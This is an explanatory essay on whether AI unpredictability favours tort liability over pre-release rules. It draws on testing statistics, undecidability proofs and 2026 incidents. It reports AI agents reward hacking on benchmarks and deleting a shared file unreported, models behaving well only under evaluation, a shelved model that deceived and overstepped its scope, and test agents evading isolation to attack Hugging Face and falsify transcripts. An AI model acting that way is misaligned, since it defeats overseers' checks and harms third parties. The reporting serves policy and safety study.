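# Whether the Unpredictability of AI Behavior Favors Liability over Advance Rules

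## The argument from unpredictability and the two kinds of law it compares

Developers often cannot predict what an AI system will do. Some writers make an argument from unpredictability, concluding that the law should make developers pay for harm after it happens rather than require them to obtain approval or meet detailed standards before release. Others conclude from the same fact that there should be more control before release. The disagreement reached national politics in the United States in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown and an adviser to President Trump replied that product liability already gave them enough reason to be careful.

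### Advance rules and liability

An advance rule, or ex ante rule, is a legal duty that applies before any harm occurs. A speed limit is one, because a driver who exceeds it breaks the law even if the road is empty. For AI, legislatures or agencies could set safety standards, and officials could then check whether companies meet them and act against those that do not (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). Licensing, also called pre-approval, is a stricter kind of advance rule. It forbids an activity until an authority permits it, just as people may not drive alone until they have passed a test. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, gives the example of prescription drugs, which the US Food and Drug Administration must approve before anyone can use them.

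Liability, or ex post liability, is a duty to pay for harm after it has occurred. If a driver who is texting hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue, and a court can order the driver to pay for the injury. In the United States and Britain, most of this law is tort law, which judges have developed case by case and legislatures can change. A speeding fine also comes after the event, but it is part of the advance rules because the driver owes it whether or not anyone was harmed. Liability also affects behavior beforehand, though indirectly, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

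The strength of that reason depends on the standard a court applies. Under negligence, defendants pay only if they took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. Van der Merwe and colleagues list keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas among the activities that carry strict liability, so the owner of an escaped tiger pays for the harm it causes even if the cage was sound. They think frontier AI development could conceivably be added, but they note that courts are reluctant to add to the list.

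The difference is larger than it may look, because courts ask a narrow question in negligence cases. Weil points out that when an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to treat AI companies the same way, asking whether they followed established safety practices but not whether they should have built such a system at all. Strict liability gives a company a financial reason to consider whether it should build the system, too.

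Product liability, the term that dominated the American dispute, is the body of tort law for makers of products. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of strict and negligence-like standards that varies from state to state, though people often loosely call it strict. They add that American courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it comes inside a physical one.

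### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody can predict, before release, how an AI system will behave.
2. An advance rule can work only if the people who write or apply it can predict the harm they want to prevent.
3. Liability can work without such a prediction, because a court deals with harm that has already occurred.
4. Therefore liability is the better instrument for AI.

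The first premise depends heavily on what counts as predicting. A car insurer cannot name the customers who will crash next year but can estimate fairly well how many will. A developer may likewise be able to estimate how often a system will misbehave (a rate prediction) without knowing when or how, and some rules may require only that estimate. Some writers defend a much stronger version of the premise with proofs of undecidability, which show that no algorithm can answer certain yes-or-no questions correctly in every case.

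The second premise fits some advance rules better than others. Officials need to forecast a system's behavior if they must certify that it will never cause harm. They can predict much less if they only require an off switch, or allow release to a thousand users before release to a million. Licensing falls between these, and how much prediction it requires depends on what the authority asks an applicant to show.

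Premise 3 is true of the judge, because the harm has already happened by the time of a lawsuit and the court doesn't have to forecast it. The premise is doubtful when applied to the developer. Liability prevents harm only by making developers expect to pay for it, and a developer who doesn't know about a danger has no particular reason to guard against it. For this reason the economist Steven Shavell, comparing liability with regulation, gave weight to which side knows more about the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that under liability each company acts on its own estimate of the danger, so the companies that release models most eagerly may be the ones that underestimate it most. They also observe that courts typically refuse damages for injuries they consider unforeseeable. A developer could then cite premise 1 in its defense.

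Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the developer can pay for the harm and the legislature has to choose between liability and advance rules.

### Who argues this, and how much of it

Howell (2024) comes closest to making the full argument in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Howell distinguishes risk, where a manager can say what might go wrong and how likely it is, from uncertainty, where the manager can do neither. She accepts that risk management suits older, symbolic AI, which engineers built for precision. But she thinks it fails for generative models, because they adapt continually and vary without limit, and because people use them in institutions that are themselves hard to predict. She concludes that rules built on risk management cannot prevent harm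 that nobody could have known about, and that society must accept some harm while it learns.

Howell's report supports much of the case against general regulation of AI, but less of the case for lawsuits. She recommends insurance arrangements and, in passages quoted in HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*, proposes one or more funds, possibly international, to compensate people who are harmed. A compensation fund helps victims, but it gives a developer a reason to take care only if the developer's contributions rise with the danger it creates. Howell also sees some benefit in letting independent third parties evaluate models and their training data. She prefers rules written for a particular use over generic ones, but these are still advance rules.

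A later article from the same institute, AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), gives the example of the British Locomotives Act of 1865. The Act required a person carrying a red flag to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-powered vehicle on the road, which held the vehicle to walking pace. Parliament did not repeal the rule until 1896. According to the article, the law deprived the public of faster travel, guarded against a danger more typical of horses, and left road users unprepared for fast vehicles once the flag was gone, so that more people were harmed. The article gives no figures for that last claim. The example is also imperfect evidence for premise 2, because lawmakers in 1865 could have learned that an engine is less likely to bolt than a horse. They mistakenly borrowed a rule from an older technology, and a regulator can make the same mistake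 about a machine that behaves quite predictably.

The International Center for Law & Economics makes the more modest claim in its regulatory comments that prescriptive rules often do more harm than good when regulators have little information about a new technology, and that AI is an acute case. This claim leaves room for advance rules that impose little burden or that regulators can easily revise.

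Weil's post on the website of the Institute for Law and AI bases its argument on disagreement about AI's risks rather than on unpredictability. He was answering Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who had defended a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation partly on the ground that nobody yet fully understands the technology. Weil argues instead that strict rules are expensive, so a legislature can pass them only if people broadly agree on how large the risks are and how much they would pay to reduce them. Approval systems depend on officials who can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, which is hard while experts disagree about the risks. Liability, he argues, needs no such agreement in advance, because developers will pay little if the optimists are right and few people are injured, but a lot if the pessimists are right.

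This version is harder to attack through premise 1, because it would hold even if some experts could predict AI behavior well, as long as others did not believe them. It does depend on developers knowing more than officials do. Weil writes that liability "harnesses private-sector expertise through market incentives," and the advantage shrinks where that expertise is missing. His claim about agreement also applies more easily to using liability law than to enacting it. The strict liability he favors would in most cases require a new statute, and he helped design one, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. It addresses cases such as one in which a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business and the agent turns to phishing and identity theft. The original developer would have to pay if the victim proved that the conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user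 nor any company that had modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. To pass the bill, a majority of legislators would still have to agree that this is fair.

Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani (2024), in *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, accept the first premise in strong terms but do not draw the conclusion. The Economic Advisory Council to India's prime minister issued their working paper with a disclaimer that the government does not endorse its contents. A complex adaptive system has many parts that interact and change in ways nobody can work out from the parts alone, so a small disturbance can have a very large effect. The three argue that because AI is such a system, regulators cannot rely on impact analysis and risk assessment beforehand. They fault the European Union for assuming it can sort AI systems into classes of risk.

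The measures they propose instead are nevertheless mostly advance rules:

- partitions between AI systems, on the model of firebreaks in a forest, so that one failure does not spread
- manual overrides in critical infrastructure, and approval by several qualified people before a high-risk action
- mandatory periodic audits, and standard reports of failures
- a specialist regulator and a national register of algorithms
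- liability that the law assigns beforehand, so that developers and operators have a stake in the outcome

They use "open licensing" of core algorithms to mean opening the algorithms to outside auditors, and they do not propose requiring pre-approval.

Sanyal and colleagues take the stock market as their model. No regulator can predict a crash, but exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when an index crosses a set threshold, and these work without any forecast of when or why the index will fall. Sanyal and colleagues admit that the parallel with AI is imperfect. A market has a price index to watch, and it is less clear what the equivalent would be for a general-purpose AI system. Still, the circuit breaker is a counterexample to premise 2 as it stands, because it is a useful advance rule that limits the damage from events rule-makers could not foresee.

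### The opposite inference

Other legal scholars treat unpredictability as a reason to act early. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describe much the same technology as Howell does. Models learn to do things that nobody programmed, some of their abilities surprise even their developers, and their inner workings are opaque. One example they give is ChatGPT, which was trained on language but turned out to play chess well. They also cite an experiment on a model that Meta had trained, at an estimated cost of $5 million, to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology removed the safeguards with about $200 of further training, and the model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. The article concedes that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. Still, a test of the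 original model would have been a poor guide to what the altered one would do.

Arbel and colleagues also argue that governments should take a precautionary approach because neither the benefits nor the costs of AI can be known with certainty at present. This approach includes oversight of the technology itself, including research and development, in addition to rules for particular applications. They keep litigation as one of the tools. They cite earlier work on advance regulation, including Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale's article *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence: Toward Ex Ante Justification for a Disruptive Technology*, which, as its title indicates, calls for justification to come first. An applicant for a license has to make a case before the activity begins, so unresolved doubt delays release, whereas under liability alone release goes ahead and the doubt remains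 until somebody is hurt.

Both camps accept that AI behavior is unpredictable, but they disagree about how large the harm could be. Howell can call some harm inevitable and worth learning from because she has in mind harm that a society can compensate and then correct. Arbel and colleagues include, as a worst case, threats to human existence, which would make both compensation and correction impossible. Unpredictability alone does not settle the disagreement, because someone who cannot predict what a system will do cannot know whether its worst failure will be small or very large.

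### The dispute of September 2026

The American dispute began on a weekend in mid-September, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's "AI czar" until March, told the companies to slow down if they wished but to ask for nothing in return. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes him as saying they should stop pretending to need "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability." He also rejected an antitrust waiver, which he thought they would use to form a cartel.

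Sacks also preferred liability to advance rules, but for a reason other than unpredictability. According to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he thought safety was the developers' job and the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic." That position assumes developers can make their systems safe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can tell what the systems will do. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) compared Sacks's preference with European law, under which standalone software counts as a product subject to strict liability from December 9, 2026. The comparison holds for only part of European law, since the EU's AI Act also places duties on developers before any harm occurs.

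A few days later Sacks shared an interview with Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the technology company Palantir and a small investor in Anthropic. Lonsdale attacked regulation and wanted AI companies to be liable for the damage they do. His main worry seems to have been market power. *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (Brock, 2026) reported that he warned at a Reuters event of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy" and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of pushing in that direction.

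The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered both men on September 17 in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). He agreed that AI companies should be liable but denied that this counts against regulation, and wrote that commercial aviation has and needs both. He quoted Karen Kornbluh, a former director of the National AI Office, who listed what governments apply to cars, planes, drugs and financial services: standards, verification, incident reporting and investigation, and liability. He also quoted the investor Mark Cuban, who had told Sacks that his position "presumes we can pass new laws specific to AI" or work out how existing law applies. Cuban's objection would also apply to Weil's proposal.

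Marcus had already debated this question with Senator Josh Hawley at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Hawley argued that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that nobody knew how some existing laws applied to AI. According to Marcus, Hawley supported both liability and regulation by 2026.

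Marcus has support on the legal point, since approval supersedes liability only if a legislature provides for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American courts, by default, treat compliance with regulations as evidence of reasonable care and still let the injured person sue. Sacks's objection therefore applies to an approval process with a liability shield, and doesn't settle whether approval without one would be worth having. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over liability if they could have only one.

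Events over the summer complicated the first premise. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point to badly designed experiments at AI companies that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models had not yet reached the public, so a license required only at release would have come too late. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee how companies develop and test their models. They also call the harm "foreseeable." If they are right, the companies could have guarded against it without knowing exactly what the models would do.

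## What can and cannot be predicted about an AI system before release

When people call an AI system unpredictable, they may mean any of four things:

- Nobody can tell what it will produce on a particular occasion.
- Nobody knows exactly how often it will fail.
- It may behave differently in use than it did under test.
- It may cause kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

More testing steadily reduces uncertainty about how often a system fails. It does much less about the other three.

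### Single outputs

A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list, so the same question can get different answers. Testing cannot reveal which answer a user will get, just as rolling a die a thousand times does not reveal the next roll. Developers can switch off most of the randomness, but they would still have to run the model on every request users will ever make to know every output.

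The law rarely needs a forecast of individual cases. The Food and Drug Administration approves drugs without knowing which patients will suffer a side effect, and a drug company can set money aside for lawsuits without knowing who will sue. If premise 1 means only that single outputs are unpredictable, it is true, but it gives no reason to prefer liability to advance rules. Undecidability proofs address a separate question, whether any algorithm could guarantee good behavior in every case.

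### Failure rates

Suppose a developer runs n tests and sees no failures. If the system really fails at a rate p, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record by setting this chance to 5% and solving for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

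3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, n tests without a failure would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

Ten thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.03%. Over a billion uses, that is 300,000 failures. The real number could be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot rule out 300,000. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion clean tests. Each tenfold improvement requires ten times as many tests. That may be practical when a failure means a wrong train time, but not when one failure could kill thousands of people.

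Common failures are much easier to measure. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Researchers call this cheating reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfies the checks on a task while violating the task's purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

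Each model goes through 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs every variant of a scenario five times. The results for some of the 20 models were:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
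| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and rates differ greatly between models from the same company. Someone who knew nothing else about AI could usefully predict from this table which agents will cheat more often.

The figures are imprecise. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so a business that gave it a million similar tasks should expect somewhere between 12,000 and 78,000 cases of cheating. The interval is narrow enough to rank the model well ahead of Grok 4.7, but too wide to be confident that it beats Gemini 4 Neon. Even if a model never cheated in 125 independent runs (25 scenarios, five times each), the upper bound on its cheating rate would be 2.4%. But five runs of one scenario are not really independent. If a model did the same thing every time it was given a particular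 scenario, the 125 runs would provide only as much evidence as 25, and the upper bound would be about 12%.

### Counting the failures

The accuracy of a failure rate also depends on how well testers detect failures. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a post for the security company Dreadnode, reported an experiment in which 22 models each attempted 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The researchers audited all 1,518 runs individually. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but honestly solved only 26.1%, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating.

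Earlier audits of Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises, had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that found it in 0.3% of logs, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The audits covered different models, so closer inspection may not explain the whole gap. But NIST warned that its figures showed what its current tool had detected and were not an absolute claim about any model.

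The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had an AI model read each agent's reasoning and actions and flag any cheating. Its staff compared the flags with examples that people had found by hand to see how many the model missed. Because the model may still miss some cheating, AISI treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds.

A different solution is to plant opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) added detectable loopholes to a well-known set of programming tasks so that software could reliably record when an agent used one. This removes much of the doubt about whether an agent cheated, but only for the planted loopholes.

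Most of these errors make the reported rate of cheating too low, because the auditor has missed some of it. A regulator who relied on the 0.3% figure could have approved a system that cheats much more often. A developer who relied on it could have underestimated what it would owe in damages.

### Failures that spread

The 3/n bound assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one agent's misbehavior does not make another's more likely. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when agents can see one another's work. The study included 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in all.

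Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

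A developer that tests agents one at a time could therefore measure a low rate of cheating quite accurately and still badly underestimate how much the agents will cheat in a group. Testing whole groups would help, but a network of 256 agents would then count as closer to one test than 256. The failures would also tend to happen at the same time, and an insurer can cope with 300,000 small, unrelated losses over a year more easily than with the same number in one afternoon.

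### Behavior under test and in use

Even for a single agent, the 3/n bound applies to real use only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose one request in a thousand is of a type that the testers never included, and the system fails on half of those. Its true failure rate is 0.05%, which is above the 0.03% bound from 10,000 tests without a failure. Running ten million more of the same tests would lower the calculated bound but would not reveal the problem.

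Test conditions can differ from those in ordinary use. NIST describes agents that solved a test task with information they would not have had in a real setting, which makes them look more capable than they are. The instructions can differ too. In the Dreadnode experiment, the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. A developer that tests with strict instructions will therefore measure a lower rate than customers who give looser instructions will see. But four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the computers that ran the test. Customers may also change the model itself, as the MIT researchers did with Meta's model.

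A harder problem arises when the model can recognize a test. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, discusses a proposal to design AI agents to obey the law and to certify those intended for high-risk uses before release. She objects that an agent could learn to look law-abiding under evaluation and behave differently once oversight weakens, which she calls "performative compliance." She cites experiments from 2024 in which, as she describes them, models recognized that they were under evaluation and adjusted their behavior to pass. Tests of such a model give a misleading picture of how it will behave after release, and repeating them does not correct the error, even though it makes the result more precise.

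It is unclear how often this happens with current models. The high cheating rates show that many models misbehave in tests even when they could have behaved well, so a model that can recognize a test does not always behave well in it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a forbidden action in AISI's hacking exercises and then took it anyway. A low cheating rate is harder to interpret, because a well-behaved model and one that behaves well only when observed would get the same score.

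More realistic tests and monitoring after release both narrow the gap. Hernandez Delgado recommends combining such monitoring with a test designed to catch agents whose behavior changes with the context. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them as negligible and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many uses went well, so they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, but they do show some of what testers should look for.

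Tests that make a system look safer than it is weaken both advance rules and liability, because they lead officials to approve the system and developers to take too little care. Under liability, however, the victim can still sue without showing that the tests were wrong, as long as the law does not require the harm to have been foreseeable.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite these problems, developers do base release decisions on tests. OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported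 that the model had done worse than the previous one on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorized scope of a task and the other on reporting its own actions.

OpenAI made this decision by comparing tendencies, which did not require predicting any particular lie. The tendencies had become worse even though OpenAI had described the model as state-of-the-art in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity. An earlier model's good record is therefore weak evidence about its successor, and each new model needs its own tests. Tendencies can also improve quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra, whose Gray Swan results date from November 17, had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models. GPT-6.1 failed a different test, so the two results do not measure the size of the improvement.

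The case does not show that the tests were right, because OpenAI withheld the model and nobody will learn how it would have behaved with millions of users. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. If the tests were informative enough for OpenAI to act on, an outside authority could in principle have acted on them too. Premise 1 does not rule that out, though what such an authority should do with test results is a separate question.

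### Kinds of harm that nobody has listed

Testers must decide which behavior to count before they can measure how often it occurs. Ten thousand tests for dangerous medical advice provide no information about whether an agent will delete a customer's files, unless someone happens to notice it doing so during the tests.

Testers can search for new problems as well as count known ones. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Gray Swan runs public red-teaming competitions, and in one that ended on November 27, 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 participants had any success at all. Because the participants were trying to cause failures, the 2.8% does not predict how often ordinary use will go wrong. Such competitions are useful because thousands of people will try things that a small team of testers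 would not. But the organizers decide what counts as a success, so even a very large competition can miss harm that it was not designed to test for.

Reports from users are more open-ended. In the Reward Hacking in the Wild collection, a classifier labeled reports using fourteen categories. It gave 43.1% of them the catch-all label "other misalignment," in some cases along with a more specific one.

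More testing reduces this kind of ignorance only when it turns up something new, and there is no formula like 3/n for how much remains to be found. Testers also cannot assume that a familiar failure will remain equally harmful. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that an unchanged rate of cheating may still do more harm as capabilities improve, because a stronger model may cheat in ways that monitors miss and that cause greater damage.

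### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved both a familiar failure and an unfamiliar one. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

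OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model, by running tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

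By then, agents were known to cheat on impossible tasks, but it was new for hundreds of them to divide up the work and attack another company to do it. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the group. Measuring how often a single agent cheats would have given a tester little idea of this group behavior. One of the investigators later wrote a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence.

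MacCarthy and Beier, by contrast, called the harm foreseeable. The two views may be compatible, because whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Few people would have predicted the message board, but it was well known that an agent under test might break the rules to get a better score. METR also mentions precursor activity from June 26, more than a week before the test runs began. This might have served as a warning if somebody had noticed and understood it.

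Even afterwards, investigators had trouble working out what had happened. The transcripts were so long that METR's team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. The agents under test had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. A court that deals with harm after the event does not have to predict it, but may still have to establish the facts from records like these.

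Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reported a similar incident that August, in which agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation. Both incidents arose from evaluations, which are supposed to make release safer. A rule that requires more testing before release could therefore increase the risk of such incidents unless it also covers how companies run the tests.

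Unlike a license required only at release, liability covers harm done during testing, and California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. But the prospect of lawsuits did not prevent the incident. An advance rule on testing might have done more. The agents could coordinate because they were not isolated from one another, and a rule could have required a check of their isolation before thousands of them were started, without anyone having to predict what they would do if the isolation failed.

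## Undecidability proofs and what they imply for pre-approval

Better tests can narrow many of the gaps in what a developer knows about a system before release. Some writers argue that one gap will remain however good the tests become, because no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it will do harm. Their argument rests on a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936. Nobody disputes the theorem, but people disagree about what it implies for an authority deciding whether to approve an AI system.

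### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run forever, such as one that counts upward in search of the largest whole number. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever finish, or halt. Turing proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program and every input.

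The proof works by contradiction. Suppose somebody has written a perfect halting checker, H. A programmer could then use H to write another program, C. Given the code of any program, C uses H to check whether that program would halt if it received its own code as input. If H outputs yes, C loops forever, and if H outputs no, C halts. When C receives its own code, H has to predict whether C itself will halt. If H predicts that C will halt, C loops forever, and if H predicts that C will loop forever, C halts. H is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

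A checker can still be right about many programs, or give no answer when it cannot decide a case. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, note that some simple signs, such as the absence of certain kinds of loop, are enough to settle whether a program halts. They also note that running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, but waiting cannot establish that it never will, because a program still running after a year may halt the next day.

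### From halting to harm

A checker that could always recognize a harmful program would also solve the halting problem. The argument for this, called a reduction, has five steps.

1. Take any program T and any input I, without knowing whether T halts on I.
2. Write a new program, W. It first runs T on I, sealed off so that nothing T does can affect the outside world. If that run finishes, W does something forbidden, such as deleting a company's records.
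3. If T halts on I, W deletes the records. If T runs forever, W never gets that far. W is therefore safe exactly when T never halts.
4. Suppose a perfect safety checker exists, and give it the code of W. The answer "unsafe" would mean that T halts, and the answer "safe" would mean that it does not.
5. Because T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there is no perfect safety checker.

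The code of W can be short and clear. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and does the forbidden thing if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. A beginner could read this program, but its safety depends on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem, is that no such number exists. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10^18, so a test of any practical length will find nothing wrong.

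Englert and colleagues used a related argument against the idea that engineers could program autonomous weapons always to act morally. In their example, an engineer under suspicion delivers the software for a railway switch, along with its full source code. The software may contain a hidden branch that sends a train toward workers on a certain date or after a certain signal. A robot must detain her if the code is malicious and release her if it is not. They prove that no algorithm can always make the right choice, even if she truthfully promises that the software always finishes quickly. They took this undecidability as a reason for more control in advance, concluding that governments should closely control the development of such weapons and offering suggestions for regulation.

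Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from halting to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For instance, no algorithm can always tell whether a password checker accepts exactly one password, or whether two programs halt on the same inputs.

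The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which an inspector can settle by counting. An inspector can also check whether a program contains any instruction to delete files. If it contains none and cannot cause other software to delete them, the inspector can conclude that it will not delete files without solving the halting problem. Inspectors can check some advance rules in this way because the rules concern how developers build a system and what they connect it to.

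### The claim about superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the reduction to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. They imagine a control program that lets the AI act if and only if the action will harm nobody. Such a program would need a perfect harm checker, and the reduction shows that none can exist.

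A theorem about all programs does not automatically apply to a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Under this assumption, the difficulty lies in the AI's input rather than its code. Even if the designers understood the code completely, somebody could give the AI W to run, and the designers could not predict what it would do without knowing whether T halts.

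The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research center at the University of Cambridge, disputed that assumption in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), arguing that designers could build even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs. CSER was responding to press coverage that presented the article as a proof that safe AI is impossible. It pointed out that engineers routinely predict what particular programs will do and have formally verified an operating system, meaning they mathematically proved it correct. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

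Many developers have not taken that route. Today's AI agents often have a command line and can write and run their own code, so in this respect they fit the assumption better than the systems of 2021 did. No checker could determine, for every possible task, whether such an agent will do something forbidden. But developers can still restrict the computer the agent runs on, for example by giving it no access to the records they want to protect.

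Alfonseca and colleagues also made their claim more cautious over time. In a preprint (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues 2016), they called containment impossible in principle, but in the 2021 article they say this only of "total containment." In the later version, they also acknowledge that approximate solutions exist for other undecidable problems. At best, they write, anyone deciding whether a machine is harmful would have to accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive." They note that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee that none will start a nuclear war, and are confident for practical purposes that none will. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but they say that computability theory cannot settle that question.

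In *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, Brennan (2023) applies the halting problem to proposals to define ethical norms for AI and legally require systems to conform to them. Brennan concludes that neither developers nor regulators have a procedure that can determine in advance whether a system will conform consistently, for all systems and all inputs. Some procedures will work in some cases. This result does not favor a legal system that relies on the developer's foresight over one that relies on the regulator's.

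Brennan also doubts that the law can settle questions that computation cannot. It is unsettled which rules should determine liability for the use or misuse of AI and how they would apply in particular cases. Brennan adds that current legal proposals may themselves violate the norm of explicability, the idea that people should be able to understand how a decision is made. These doubts weaken any argument that goes straight from undecidability to liability. But they do not follow from the halting problem, and legislators could remove some of them by writing clearer statutes.

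### What a gatekeeper can confirm

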